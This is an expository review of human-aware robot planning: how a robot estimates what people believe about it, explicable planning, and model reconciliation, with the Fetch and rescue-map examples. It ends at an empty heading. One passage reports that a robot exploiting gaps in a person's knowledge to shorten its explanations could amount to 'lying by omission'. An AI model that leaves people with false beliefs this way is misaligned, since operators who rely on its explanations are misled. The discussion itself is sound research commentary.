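# Where a Robot Gets Its Model of What People Believe About It

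## The model a robot needs of what people believe about it

In human-aware planning, a branch of artificial intelligence research, a robot takes account of what the people near it know and expect when it chooses its actions. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, give a small example of why it might need to. A robot has to cross a grid of cells to a goal straight ahead. Its arm sticks out and might hit the wall on the direct route, so the better plan is to go round, which it does. A bystander who has not thought about the arm sees the robot move away from a goal that is right in front of it.

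The bystander's reasoning and the robot's plan are both sound, but they start from different descriptions of the robot. The robot could take the direct route and accept the risk to its arm, or go around and mention the arm. Either way, it needs some idea of what the bystander believes about it, which no sensor measures.

### Planning models

These descriptions are planning models. Sreedharan and his co-authors use a standard form called STRIPS, in which a model has five parts: a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, a cost for each action, a starting state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. For example, moving from cell 1 to cell 2 requires the robot to be at cell 1, and it makes "at cell 2" true and "at cell 1" false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads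 from the starting state to a state where the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost.

Suppose the direct route takes four moves and the detour takes six, and an ordinary move has a penalty of 1. Two of the direct moves pass close to the wall, and the robot's own model gives each of those a penalty of 5 because of the arm. The direct route's total penalty is then 12 and the detour's is 6, so the robot takes the detour. In the bystander's version of the model, every move has a penalty of 1, so the direct route totals only 4 and the detour appears to waste two moves.

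A STRIPS action always has the same result. Where results are uncertain, researchers use a Markov decision process instead. It also has states and actions, but an action leads to each possible next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. Each step brings a reward or a penalty. The solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the robot might be in. Such a model could represent the arm as a one-in-ten chance of a collision. The bystander might be wrong about that probability or about the penalty for a collision.

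### Four models

When the same robot brings supplies down a hospital corridor to a storeroom where a nurse is waiting for them, four models are involved.

| Model | What it contains | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| M^R, the robot's model | The actions, costs, starting state and goal that the robot plans with | The two moves past the wall cost 5 each; the goal is the storeroom |
| M^H, the human's task model | What the person knows, wants and can do in the task | The nurse wants the supplies before the ward round, can walk past the wall easily and can unlock the storeroom |
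| M^R_h, the human mental model | The model that the person believes the robot has | Every move costs the robot 1; the goal is the storeroom |
| The estimated mental model | The robot's approximation of M^R_h | The nurse knows about the arm, so the moves past the wall cost 5 each |

The nurse is wrong about the robot here, and the robot is wrong about the nurse. Correcting one mistake leaves the other in place. To help, the robot also needs an estimate of M^H, which covers the nurse's own abilities, for instance to foresee that the nurse will unlock the door. Most older work on human-robot teams dealt with that estimate, but it does not cover how the robot's own behaviour looks to the nurse.

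M^R and M^H also differ in kind from M^R_h. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the robot can carry out any plan that follows from M^R, and the person can carry out any plan that follows from M^H, but M^R_h only records what the person expects of the robot. Some plans that follow from M^R_h may break the robot, so it cannot plan with M^R_h in place of its own model, however well it knows M^R_h.

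Papers use different symbols for these models. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses M^H for the person's model of the robot, which later work calls M^R_h. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati) first gives the robot's estimate of that model its own symbol, then uses M^R_h for both because "this is all the robot has access to". That is true, and using one symbol shortens the formulas. However, the formulas then leave out the one gap the robot cannot see, between what the nurse believes and the robot's estimate of those beliefs.

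### Conforming and explaining

A robot can use its estimate in two main ways. One is explicable planning, in which it chooses a plan close to what the person expects, even if that plan has a higher cost. The planner takes M^R, M^R_h and a measure of distance between plans. Among the plans that work in M^R, it picks the one nearest to some plan that the person would expect. The distance might be based on the actions two plans have in common or on their costs. With costs, a plan is explicable if it reaches the goal in M^R and its cost in M^R_h is close to the lowest possible there. In the corridor, the robot takes the direct route the nurse expects, at a cost of 12, although a plan with a cost of 6 was available.

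Sometimes no plan the robot can execute comes anywhere near the expectation, or the nearest one is far too expensive. The other course is then to keep the plan and change the expectation. Chakraborti and his co-authors named this model reconciliation in 2017. The robot starts with a plan π that is optimal in M^R and looks for a set of facts E about its own model to tell the person. Write C(π, M) for the cost of the plan in a model M, and C*(M) for the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The explanation is complete when

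C(π, M^R_h + E) = C*(M^R_h + E),

that is, when the plan is also optimal in the person's model after the person has taken in the facts. The robot in the corridor could tell the nurse that one of the two moves past the wall costs 5. The direct route then costs 8 in the nurse's model, the detour still costs 6, and the detour makes sense. The second fact is true as well but unnecessary, and finding the smallest set that does the job, the minimally complete explanation, is a search problem in its own right.

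*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still presents the definition in much the same terms, and traces it to what psychologists call theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs and wants to others. The definition idealises the listener, because Chakraborti and colleagues assume in the 2017 paper that the person can compute an optimal plan as well as the planner can, and so will reach the right conclusion if given the right facts.

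Both procedures take the human mental model as an input, and in practice that input is the robot's estimate. In the mistaken estimate from the corridor example, the nurse knows about the arm. The explicable planner therefore computes that the nurse expects the detour, and selects it. The reconciliation procedure finds that the detour is already optimal in the estimated model, so it returns an empty explanation. Each procedure has succeeded by its own measure, but the nurse is as puzzled as before.

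### Why the estimate is hard to get

Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in their 2017 paper that the robot has no direct access to the person's model and would have to learn it, possibly in a different form and at a different level of detail than its own. They then assumed that the robot already has the person's model, in the same planning language as M^R, so that they could concentrate on generating explanations. A good deal of later work adopted this known-model assumption.

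Sreedharan and colleagues mention households and factory floors, where there is often a settled way to do a task and a designer can write down a fair approximation of what people expect. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) raises the practical objection that a person who depends on an assistive robot cannot be expected to spell out an entire mental model for it. That person may not even know that some object or action is missing from the robot's knowledge, and so would have no reason to mention it.

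To learn about M^R_h, a robot needs data in which the person is responding to the robot, such as an order, a correction, a question or a look of surprise. Robots can gather plenty of records of what people do, and established methods can infer goals and preferences from them. However, in a footnote to their chapter on acquiring mental models, Sreedharan and colleagues observe that traces of people's own behaviour give information only about M^H. A month of video of the nurse walking briskly past the wall shows that the nurse can do it, but not whether the nurse thinks the robot can.

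The footnote makes an exception for people who take the robot's model to be the same as their own. If most people did, the shortcut would work after all. Thellman and Ziemke (2020) provide some evidence on this in *Do You See what I See?*. They showed people videos of a humanoid robot that pointed to whichever of two baskets held a ball. An experimenter drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket, while an eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms viewers looked at in anticipation. With a blackout curtain, 11 of the 13 viewers who looked at either arm expected the robot to point to the old basket, as a person who had not seen the switch would. With a transparent curtain, nearly all viewers should have expected it to point to the new basket if they projected their own eyesight onto the robot. Six did and four did not. The samples are tiny, and the second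 result may show only that viewers were unsure. Still, a robot that assumed people think it sees what they see would have been about right in the first case and close to guessing in the second.

The formulas above treat M^R and M^R_h as lists of the same kind of item, so that a program can subtract one from the other. Sreedharan and colleagues devote a chapter to cases where this fails. One example is a program that plays the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and represents the state of play as an image or as the contents of the console's memory. A human player thinks in terms such as "next to the skull" or "on the top platform", but the console's memory contains no such labels. They collect these concepts from users and train a classifier to recognise each one, which helps only as far as the users' list is complete and the classifiers are accurate.

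Robots that learn their skills from data are in a similar position. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how non-experts judge robots that run on a general-purpose learned model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. They gave participants past and estimated success rates, along with short descriptions of likely failures, such as picking up an object other than the green tea. Participants used the success rates much as experts would and also highly valued the failure descriptions. A belief like "it gets this right four times in five, and when it fails it grabs the wrong bottle" is good knowledge of a robot, but it has no obvious place in a list of preconditions and effects.

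Just asking people what they believe isn't enough, partly because they may not be able to say. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) notes that people generally find it hard to report their beliefs about the nature of AI systems accurately, so researchers tend to ask about particular capacities, such as whether a system can remember things or have intentions.

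The other problem is that people draw conclusions about the robot from the questions it asks. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that is learning to put away dishes. It already knows where to stack them and is unsure only how high to carry them. To learn the most from one answer, it shows its user two motions and asks which is better. One stays low and stacks the dishes, and the other stays high throughout and does not stack them. The user reasonably concludes that the robot is still confused about stacking. If both motions ended with the dishes stacked, the question would give a more accurate impression, so the paper has the robot weigh what it would learn from a question against what the question would reveal to the user. This robot was asking about the user's preferences, which belong to M^H, but its question also changed M^R_h. A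 robot that asks about M^R_h directly will probably change it too.

Sometimes the side effect is moral. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2020) look at robots that ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguous command, before any moral reasoning. If someone tells such a robot to smash the vase when two vases are in view, it asks which one, implying that it is willing to smash a vase.

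People's beliefs about a robot also change when nobody asks anything. In a further experiment, Thellman and Ziemke let viewers watch the robot repeatedly do the opposite of what people tended to expect, locating the ball despite the blackout curtain or failing to locate it behind the transparent one. Correct predictions rose from 26% on the first trial to 64% on the second, then stayed around 70%. An estimate of viewers' beliefs that was accurate before the first trial would have been out of date by the second. When people were told in advance about the robot's eyesight and hearing, 63% of predictions were correct, compared with 44% when they were not. The difference was not statistically significant overall, although it was for the blackout curtain alone. With fewer than 40 predictions in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. But model reconciliation relies on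 people absorbing what the robot tells them and reasoning from it, and these figures are a reason to check that they do.

Any method that supplies an estimate of M^R_h raises the same four questions. The first is what the robot or its designer observes, such as a shared map, a hand on a joystick, or a brain signal. The second is what must be assumed to infer a belief about the robot from that observation, which may have more to do with the person's own wants and abilities. The third is what form the estimate takes. It may be a complete planning model, a set of candidate models, or only a prediction that a given step will puzzle someone, and a planner that compares costs can do little with a bare yes or no. The fourth is how an error would show. In the corridor, it would not show until the nurse asked what the robot was doing or pushed it back onto the direct route.

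## Writing the model by hand: the Fetch robot and the rescue map

The simplest way to supply M^R_h is to write it by hand. A designer, or a researcher setting up an experiment, decides what people are likely to believe about the robot and expresses it in the same planning language as M^R. The robot doesn't have to observe anyone, and its planner gets a complete model, but the model's accuracy depends on the designer's judgement. Chakraborti and colleagues took this approach in their 2017 paper, using Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, as their example.

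### Fetch and the block

Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone steering it for the first time would not guess this. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2021) has a photograph of a Fetch that fractured its head in an accident, which Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati attribute to a mistaken model of the robot's actions.

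In the example, Fetch has to carry a block from location 1 to location 2. The robot and the person agree on the starting state, the goal, and how picking up and putting down work. They disagree about how moving and tucking work.

| Action | In M^R | In M^R_h |
|---|---|---|
| Move from location 1 to location 2 | Requires the robot at location 1, arm tucked, torso lowered; puts the robot at location 2 | Requires the robot at location 1; puts the robot at location 2 |
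| Tuck | Tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Tucks the arm |
| Crouch | Lowers the torso | Lowers the torso |

The lowest-cost plan in M^R is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. It needs no separate crouch, because tucking the arm also lowers the torso. In M^R_h, the robot can move without tucking its arm first, so the lowest-cost plan is to pick up the block, move and put it down. If every action has a cost of 1, the robot's plan costs 4 but the person expects one that costs 3, so the tuck looks pointless to them.

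The models differ in three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso. The robot only has to mention that moving requires a tucked arm. The person can then see, without knowing anything about the torso, that the three-action plan would fail and that the robot's plan is the best one left.

### Searching for the smallest explanation

To find that fact automatically, a program first writes out each model as a set of elementary facts, such as "move has the precondition arm-tucked" or "the starting state includes gripper-empty". An explanation E is a set of changes to these facts, and the program looks for the smallest E that meets the completeness condition, C(π, M^R_h + E) = C*(M^R_h + E). Each change must either add a fact that is in M^R or remove one that is not. Chakraborti and his co-authors note that without this restriction,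 the planner could also generate explanations that are false according to the robot's own model.

The search starts from M^R_h with no changes made. It keeps a queue of candidate models and repeats three steps:

1. Take the candidate with the fewest changes.
2. Compute what the robot's plan costs in that model and the lowest cost of any plan in it. If the two are equal, stop and return the changes.
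3. Otherwise, make each possible single change towards M^R, and add the resulting models to the queue unless the search has already dealt with them.

Models with one change come out of the queue before models with two, so the first one to pass the test gives the smallest explanation. For Fetch, the search has to look at no more than four models:

| What the person has learned | Cost of the robot's plan | Lowest cost of any plan |
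|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 |
| Tucking lowers the torso | 4 | 3 |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Plan fails | 4 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 4 | 4 |

Learning a true fact can worsen a person's understanding of the robot's plan. Someone who learns only that the robot must lower its torso to move will expect it to crouch. They will think the plan cannot work, because in their model tucking leaves the torso up.

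The program can easily compute the cost of the robot's own plan by adding up the costs of its four actions. Finding the lowest cost of any plan is much harder, because the program has to establish that no other plan has a lower cost. It has to solve a planning problem from scratch for every candidate model, since changing a single fact can rule out the old best plan or make a better one possible. With ten differences, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible models.

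Chakraborti and colleagues measured how quickly search time grows in BlocksWorld, a standard test domain about stacking blocks. Raising the number of differences from three to ten increased the time from 2 seconds to 48 on one problem and from 18 seconds to nearly two hours on another. They then tried the most relevant changes first, meaning those that involve actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person currently expects. This cut one BlocksWorld search from 178 seconds to 127 but hardly helped in a logistics domain. They also replaced the optimality check with tests that take less computation, such as checking that every action in the plan contributes something to a later one. On two logistics problems, this shortcut returned three facts when a complete explanation needed all five.

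The explanations were usually short. In BlocksWorld and a planetary rover domain, one to three facts were enough when the robot's model and the human model differed in ten places. No people took part in these tests, however. The researchers made each "human" model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model.

Later theoretical work confirmed that the problem itself is hard. In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) placed it in Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that involve deciding whether some choice exists that no counterexample can defeat. Here the choice is a set of facts, and a counterexample is a better plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* notes that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps with continuous change such as a draining battery, so no program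 can carry out the check in every case.

Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) say in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* that most methods still search blindly. One of their alternatives turns the search into a game. A leader chooses the facts to tell the person and then carries out the robot's plan, and a follower tries to show that the plan fails or that a shorter one exists. If the follower can do neither, the explanation is valid. This lets existing planners for such games do the search.

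A minimally complete explanation can also stop working. If the person later reads in the manual that Fetch must lower its torso before moving, but still thinks tucking leaves the torso up, the robot's plan will seem to be missing a crouch. To prevent this, the 2017 paper defines a minimally monotonic explanation, the smallest one that keeps the plan optimal whatever other true facts the person learns about the robot. For Fetch, it contains two facts: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it. This protects well against true facts learned later, but not against a false belief that the designer never wrote into M^R_h, such as the belief that Fetch can toss the block across the room.

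### Planning from a questionnaire

Explicable planning can use the same kind of hand-written model. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) assume the person expects the lowest-cost plans in M^R_h. The robot then looks for a plan whose cost plus distance from the nearest expected plan is low. They measure distance by comparing the two plans' actions, the links where one action sets up the next, and the states the plans pass through. They combine these three measures into one score with a regression model fit to people's ratings of sample plans.

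Their experiment with a simulated autonomous car shows how a person writes M^R_h. Twenty people with driving licences answered eight questions about what such a car should do. Sixteen agreed that it should stay in the centre of its lane unless it is changing lanes, so the modeller made this a precondition for accelerating and slowing down. Opinion split almost evenly on two questions, and the modeller left those out.

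The result is a composite that may not match any one driver's views. The six remaining questions drew 19 minority answers, so at least 5 of the 20 drivers, and perhaps as many as 19, disagreed with the majority about something. The questions were also about what the car *should* do, which is not quite the same as what drivers believe it *will* do. Transcription can introduce errors too. For four-way stops, the paper's tally gives 15 votes to waiting until the intersection is clear, but its text calls waiting for one's turn the majority view, and the model is based on that, so either the tally or the text must be wrong.

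Even so, the model was good enough to be useful. Ten test subjects gave the explicable plans higher average scores than the lowest-cost plans on all 13 test problems. A typical improvement was to signal before changing lanes instead of afterwards. In a second experiment, a Fetch delivered drinks and electronic devices, and a domain expert wrote M^R_h from the usual expectations of robots with a similar build. The expert assumed people would think it risky to carry a cup and a device on the same tray, so this had a higher cost in M^R_h. The explicable plans made separate trips, and nine test subjects rated them above the lower-cost plans. Rough guesses about people in general may therefore be enough to avoid the most obviously odd behaviour. An explanation has to be more precise, because it is meant to supply exactly the facts that one person lacks.

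### The rescue map

Chakraborti and colleagues tested such explanations on people in two studies, which they circulated in 2018 and presented at a human-robot interaction conference in 2019. In the studies' scenario, a robot searches a damaged building after a disaster while a human commander stays outside. Both started with the building's blueprint, but rubble now blocks some paths and collapsed walls have opened others. Only the robot has the current map, so a sensible route can look roundabout or impossible to the commander.

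In the first study, participants played the robot. They saw the current map, a plan and a teammate's faulty map, and they marked changes on the teammate's map to show that the plan was correct and the best available. Each did this for 12 plans. Twelve participants received only these instructions, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The experimenters asked another 10 participants to use as little information as they could, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can produce the kind of explanation the algorithm looks for, but they don't seem to do it unprompted, at least when the maps are small and listing every difference is easy.

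Some participants also left out facts that the algorithm would include. If the robot had already driven down a supposedly blocked corridor, they expected the teammate to work out that the corridor was clear, an inference that a fixed M^R_h does not account for.

The second study put 27 participants in the commander's position. For each of 12 maps, they saw a robot's plan and judged whether it was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 if they asked for an explanation. They could also pass. Explanations appeared as changes to their map. Some gave all the differences, some a minimally complete set, and some only what the plan needed in order to work.

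The great majority of participants who asked for an explanation judged the plan correctly. They could also tell when an explanation showed that a plan would work but not that it was the best one. These results support the idea that people can take in a few changes to a model and re-evaluate a plan.

Participants' requests for explanations fit the theory less well. Participants should have been puzzled when a plan was suboptimal on their own map, but about 40% of the time they did not ask for an explanation. When the plan was already optimal on that map, they still asked about a third of the time. The experimenters attribute the missing requests mostly to people's limited ability to work out the best route, and the unnecessary ones to the caution that the scoring encouraged. These rates are approximate. The 2018 version by Chakraborti and colleagues bases them on 382 cases that called for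 an explanation, 25 compromise plans and 40 explicable plans, although 27 people with 12 maps each would make only 324 cases in total.

Under the scoring rules, a request increased a participant's expected score if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 7 percentage points. Participants who did not ask were therefore probably fairly confident, and they may have had good reason to be, because the experimenters had told them that the robot's map might differ from theirs. Knowing this, they could see a strange detour and conclude that there must be rubble ahead. On this reading, M^R_h was the map on the screen plus the belief that the robot's map might be more accurate, but the planner's version of M^R_h contained only the map on the screen.

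The studies also allow a rough comparison between conforming and explaining. The robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts of explanation. Explicable plans needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. A compromise, with one fact of explanation, had a cost of 8.5. Explaining a few facts therefore let the robot use much lower-cost plans, but it could choose the right facts only because it had an exact copy of the participant's map.

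The robot had a correct copy of the participant's map because the experimenters had made both maps. They did not have to find out what a participant believed about the building, and they never tested the robot with a wrong copy. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* cites these studies as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans. The studies do support the claim that a robot with a correct M^R_h can give useful explanations, but they offer no evidence that a robot could get M^R_h right.

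### When a designer can know

The known-model assumption is reasonable in some workplaces. Rescue teams often start from a shared blueprint, as Chakraborti and colleagues argue, and the robot can record how the building has changed since. Training material can also provide a shared starting point. The need to tuck Fetch's arm comes from its user manual, so an employer with good training records would know which operators have at least had the chance to learn it. If the robot also logs its briefings, it can update M^R_h each time it reports a blocked corridor. Kulkarni and colleagues add that most products already contain some built-in model of what users expect. Without a hand-written model, a robot would often realistically end up with a worse one that nobody has examined.

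In their 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues treat M^R_h as the robot's approximation of what the person believes, whatever form those beliefs take. They remark that there is "no PDDL inside the human's head" (PDDL is the standard language for writing planning models), so the assumption doesn't require anyone to think in code.

The assumption also makes an algorithm easier to test. If a participant misjudges a plan after hearing an explanation, and the experimenter doesn't know what the participant believed beforehand, the cause could be a bad estimate of those beliefs, a bad explanation or a mistake in the participant's reasoning. Giving participants the map largely removes the first possibility. Chakraborti and colleagues also argue that their results remain valid for later methods that work with incomplete models, because those methods produce the same kind of explanation.

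The argument from records is weaker than the argument from clean testing. A training record or log shows what someone had the chance to learn, but people forget, skim and misunderstand. In Thellman and Ziemke's curtain experiments, telling people about the robot's senses did not make their predictions reliable.

### Users who bring their own beliefs

A robot's blueprint leaves out what people think the robot can see, carry or learn, and most people have ideas about that before they meet one. *What you need to know about a learning robot*, a 2023 study of lay users, asked participants how they imagined training a robot for a task, both before and after they tried it. They arrived with a variety of ideas, although none had more than a medium knowledge of robotics. A designer would have had to pick one of those ideas as the default, which would have been wrong for participants who had different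 ones.

The robot's appearance also matters. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) compared the explanations people expected from three domestic service robots. The more human-like the robot looked, the more those explanations referred to mental capacities such as perception. Two robots with the same software and the same job may therefore need different versions of M^R_h, and the designer could not learn this from M^R.

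A model that is right at the start can also go out of date, because the person may revise their own beliefs without the robot knowing. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) gives this as a reason to drop the known-model assumption. For example, a rescue commander might hear over the radio that a corridor is clear. The robot would then go on explaining its route based on what the commander used to believe.

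Recent papers on algorithms still tend to assume that the human's model is given. Sreedharan and Bercher's 2026 method takes it as an input, which is reasonable for a paper about faster search. Researchers whose work is closer to users are more sceptical of the assumption. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* drops it and uses a language model to infer from the user's question how their model differs from the robot's.

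*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) keeps a hand-written model but makes it much smaller. For each action of a household robot, it stores a set of next actions that a person would expect, because they follow from the order, usually go together or have occurred in that sequence before. If the robot's next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. A robot that unexpectedly heads for the dishwasher would explain that the door is closed and it is going to open it. A designer can write these sets without describing every precondition and effect, and the robot can keep separate sets for different users. But the designer still decides what counts as expected at the start, and the robot assumes that one explanation is enough for the person to expect the action next time.

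*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that neither the human nor the robot is likely to have a complete model of the task, and proposes that they correct each other through conversation. But its planned experiment gives each participant an initial mental model, much as the rescue study handed out maps. The experiment can therefore test whether conversation closes a gap the experimenters created, but not whether it uncovers beliefs participants brought with them.

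## Writing down what is unknown and asking: the rescue commander

A designer who cannot say what a rescue commander believes may still be able to list the points in doubt. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, let the robot work from such a list. In their example, a search robot at location P1 in a damaged building has to collect data at P5. The commander outside knows the goal, but the robot is unsure whether the commander believes four things:

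- the path from P1 to P9 is clear;
- the path from P4 to P5 is clear;
- the robot can use its hands;
- the robot needs its hands to clear rubble.

The robot assumes it knows the rest of M^R_h. The commander may or may not believe each of the four, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible mental models, one of which is the commander's.

### Annotated models

The robot stores all sixteen models as one annotated model, an ordinary planning model in which some entries are only possible. An action may have possible preconditions and effects in addition to its usual ones, and the starting state and goal may contain possible facts. Each possible entry f has a probability p(f), the robot's confidence that f belongs in M^R_h. Keeping or dropping each possible entry produces an ordinary model, so k possible entries represent 2^k models.

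The robot calculates the probability of a model by multiplying together p(f) for every entry the model keeps and 1 − p(f) for every entry it drops. Suppose the four beliefs above have probabilities 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, in that order. In one model, the commander thinks that the first path is clear, that the second is not, and that the robot can use its hands but does not need them for rubble. The probability of that model is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.108.

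Multiplying this way assumes the four beliefs are independent, which they may not be. A commander who missed a radio message about one path may well have missed the message about the other.

### One explanation for sixteen models

The robot could compute a minimally complete explanation for each of the sixteen models, but it would not know which one to give, and an explanation that works for one model may fail for another. Sreedharan and colleagues instead look for a conformant explanation, a single set of facts that makes the robot's plan optimal in every possible model. They define the robustness of an explanation as the total probability of the models in which it works, so a conformant explanation has a robustness of 1. The individual probabilities matter only if the designer would accept a lower robustness, such as 0.95, in return for a shorter explanation. *On Generating Monolithic and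 Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) requires only that the facts raise the probability that the person's model supports the conclusion.

In the rescue example, the conformant explanation has three facts: the robot cannot use its hands, clearing rubble requires hands, and the path from P1 to P9 is not clear. The first two work together, because a commander who hears only that the robot's hands are useless might still expect it to clear rubble some other way. The robot does not have to mention the path from P4 to P5, since its plan is optimal whatever the commander thinks about that path. (The example contains a slip. The commander is supposed to believe, wrongly, that the path from P1 to P9 is unusable, which does not fit the third fact. In a later demonstration in the same paper, the commander wrongly believes that this path is clear, which does.)

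The robot can check all sixteen models by looking at only two. In the most permissive one, both paths are clear, and the robot can use its hands but does not need them to clear rubble. In general, this model has every possible helpful effect and starting fact, none of the possible preconditions or harmful effects, and the smallest goal. The most restrictive model is the opposite. Both paths are blocked, and the robot needs its hands to clear rubble but cannot use them.

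Any plan that works in one of the sixteen models the commander might have also works in the permissive model, so no model has a better plan than the best one there. Any plan that works in the restrictive model works in all sixteen. A plan that is optimal in the permissive model and works in the restrictive one is therefore optimal in every model. Every plan that is optimal in all sixteen also passes this test, because the permissive and restrictive models are among them.

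The search for the smallest explanation then runs much as it did for a single known model, except that it applies each new fact to both extremes. With sixteen possible models, this search took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for computing an explanation for each model separately, but with two models it saved no time.

An annotated model can also represent several listeners at once, with beliefs they all share marked as certain and beliefs only some of them hold marked as possible. In the later demonstration, the commander has a colleague inside the building who wrongly thinks the path from P4 to P5 is blocked. The robot tells both of them the same three facts, one of which only the colleague needs.

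### Asking before explaining

A conformant explanation often includes things the person already knows. The commander in the example knew that clearing rubble requires hands. The robot could first ask whether the commander knows this and explain it only if the answer is no. A conditional explanation is a plan for what to ask and what to say after each answer.

A question can also make the rest of the explanation unnecessary. In one exchange, the robot asks whether the commander knows that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed, and the commander says yes. That answer rules out every model in which the robot's plan looked wasteful, so the robot stops explaining. If the commander had thought the path was free, the robot would have had to give the full conformant explanation.

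To decide whether to ask a question, the planner estimates how much it would still have to explain after each answer. It adds the smaller amount to γ times the larger, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose a yes would leave nothing to explain and a no would leave three facts. With γ = 1, the total for asking is 3, which is no better than stating the three facts straight away. With γ = 0.4, the value used in the tests, the total is 1.2, so the planner asks.

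Sreedharan and colleagues say that a robot that does this exploits gaps in the person's knowledge to keep its explanation short, which one could see as "lying by omission". They add that people also choose which reasons to mention when they explain something. In the exchange about the collapsed path, the commander may go on believing that the robot can use its hands. This belief does not harm the current plan, but it could matter once the commander orders the robot to lift something.

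The wording of the question also matters. If the robot asks "Are you aware that the path has collapsed?", it tells the commander that the path has collapsed. A commander who did not know may then say yes, and the robot would be wrong about what else the commander believes. A neutral question about the state of the path would avoid this.

In the tests, asking questions did not shorten the explanations much. Across 15 problems in three standard planning domains, the conformant explanations contained 56 facts in total. The conditional ones contained 49, and the robot asked 25 questions. A faster method used 41 facts and 40 questions. It guesses the uncertain beliefs, finds an explanation that works under those guesses, and then checks the guesses with the person. As in the 2017 tests by Chakraborti and colleagues, the human models were copies of the robot's with random conditions deleted, and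 a program looked up the answers to the robot's questions.

These questions are directly about preconditions, so they suit a planning expert better than a rescue commander. In *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020) instead have the robot pose a small planning task and infer from the answer which preconditions the person knows. Their example is an operator who has just switched to a robot like Fetch and may not know that it must tuck its arm and lower its torso before moving. The robot asks how it should get from room A to room B. An operator who says "just move" knows of neither requirement. "Crouch, then move" is supposed to show that the operator knows about the torso, "tuck, then move" about the arm, and "crouch, tuck, then move" about both.

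However, the example does not work as written. In the model that the paper gives the operator, tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so "tuck, then move" is a shortest plan for an operator who knows of either requirement or both. That answer rules out only one of the four possible models. Grover and colleagues also describe yes-or-no questions that avoid the problem. The robot chooses a task that has a solution only if the person does not believe that a particular precondition applies. For example, it might ask whether it could reach room B with its arm jammed open. With one such question for each uncertain condition, four questions could distinguish sixteen models.

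### Starting without a model

An annotated model still requires the designer to know which beliefs are in doubt. The method in *On Model Reconciliation* starts with no estimate of M^R_h, and the robot learns what it needs from the person's objections. Each side's planning model is a logic program, a set of rules from which a solver derives the shortest plan.

The robot opens with its plan and no explanation. The person can reply in four ways:

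- accept the plan;
- point out that part of the explanation is redundant;
- say which step of the plan cannot work, and why;
- offer a shorter plan.

In the paper's example, block a is on block b, and the goal is to have b on a. The robot proposes to take a off b, put it down, pick up b and stack it on a. The person replies that stacking b on a is enough. The robot checks this against M^R and replies that it would have to be holding b first. The person then suggests picking up b and stacking it. The robot answers that b must have nothing on top of it, and the person accepts the four-step plan.

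The robot keeps a queue of possible explanations and tries the smallest first. It never repeats an explanation or mentions a fact again after the person has called it redundant. The dialogue must end because there are only finitely many facts to tell. If the person is still not satisfied, their reply always lets the robot add to the queue at least one larger explanation made up entirely of real differences between the models. In the worst case, the robot eventually corrects every difference, which makes the two models the same and its plan optimal in both.

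This argument assumes that the person and the robot describe the world with the same set of basic facts, that communication is perfect, that both are truthful, and that M^R_h approximates M^R. If the person wrongly says "I knew that already", the robot will never mention the fact again, even if the explanation depends on it.

The dialogue can also end with some differences undiscovered. In the example, the person still does not realise that the robot can take one block off another only if the first is on the second. This does not affect the four-step plan, so the robot cannot notice it. On a different problem, the person might propose taking block a off block c when a is somewhere else, which would reveal the mistake. The robot therefore learns only as much of M^R_h as the current disagreement requires.

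In 72 test cases, the dialogues took between one and seven rounds and produced explanations of 2 to 41 facts. One run lasted more than an hour, nearly all of it spent computing plans. A second program gave the replies. It could always work out the shortest plan in its own model and identify the exact condition that made a step fail. A human commander is more likely to say that the route looks odd, which is not one of the four replies.

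### Assuming a standard user

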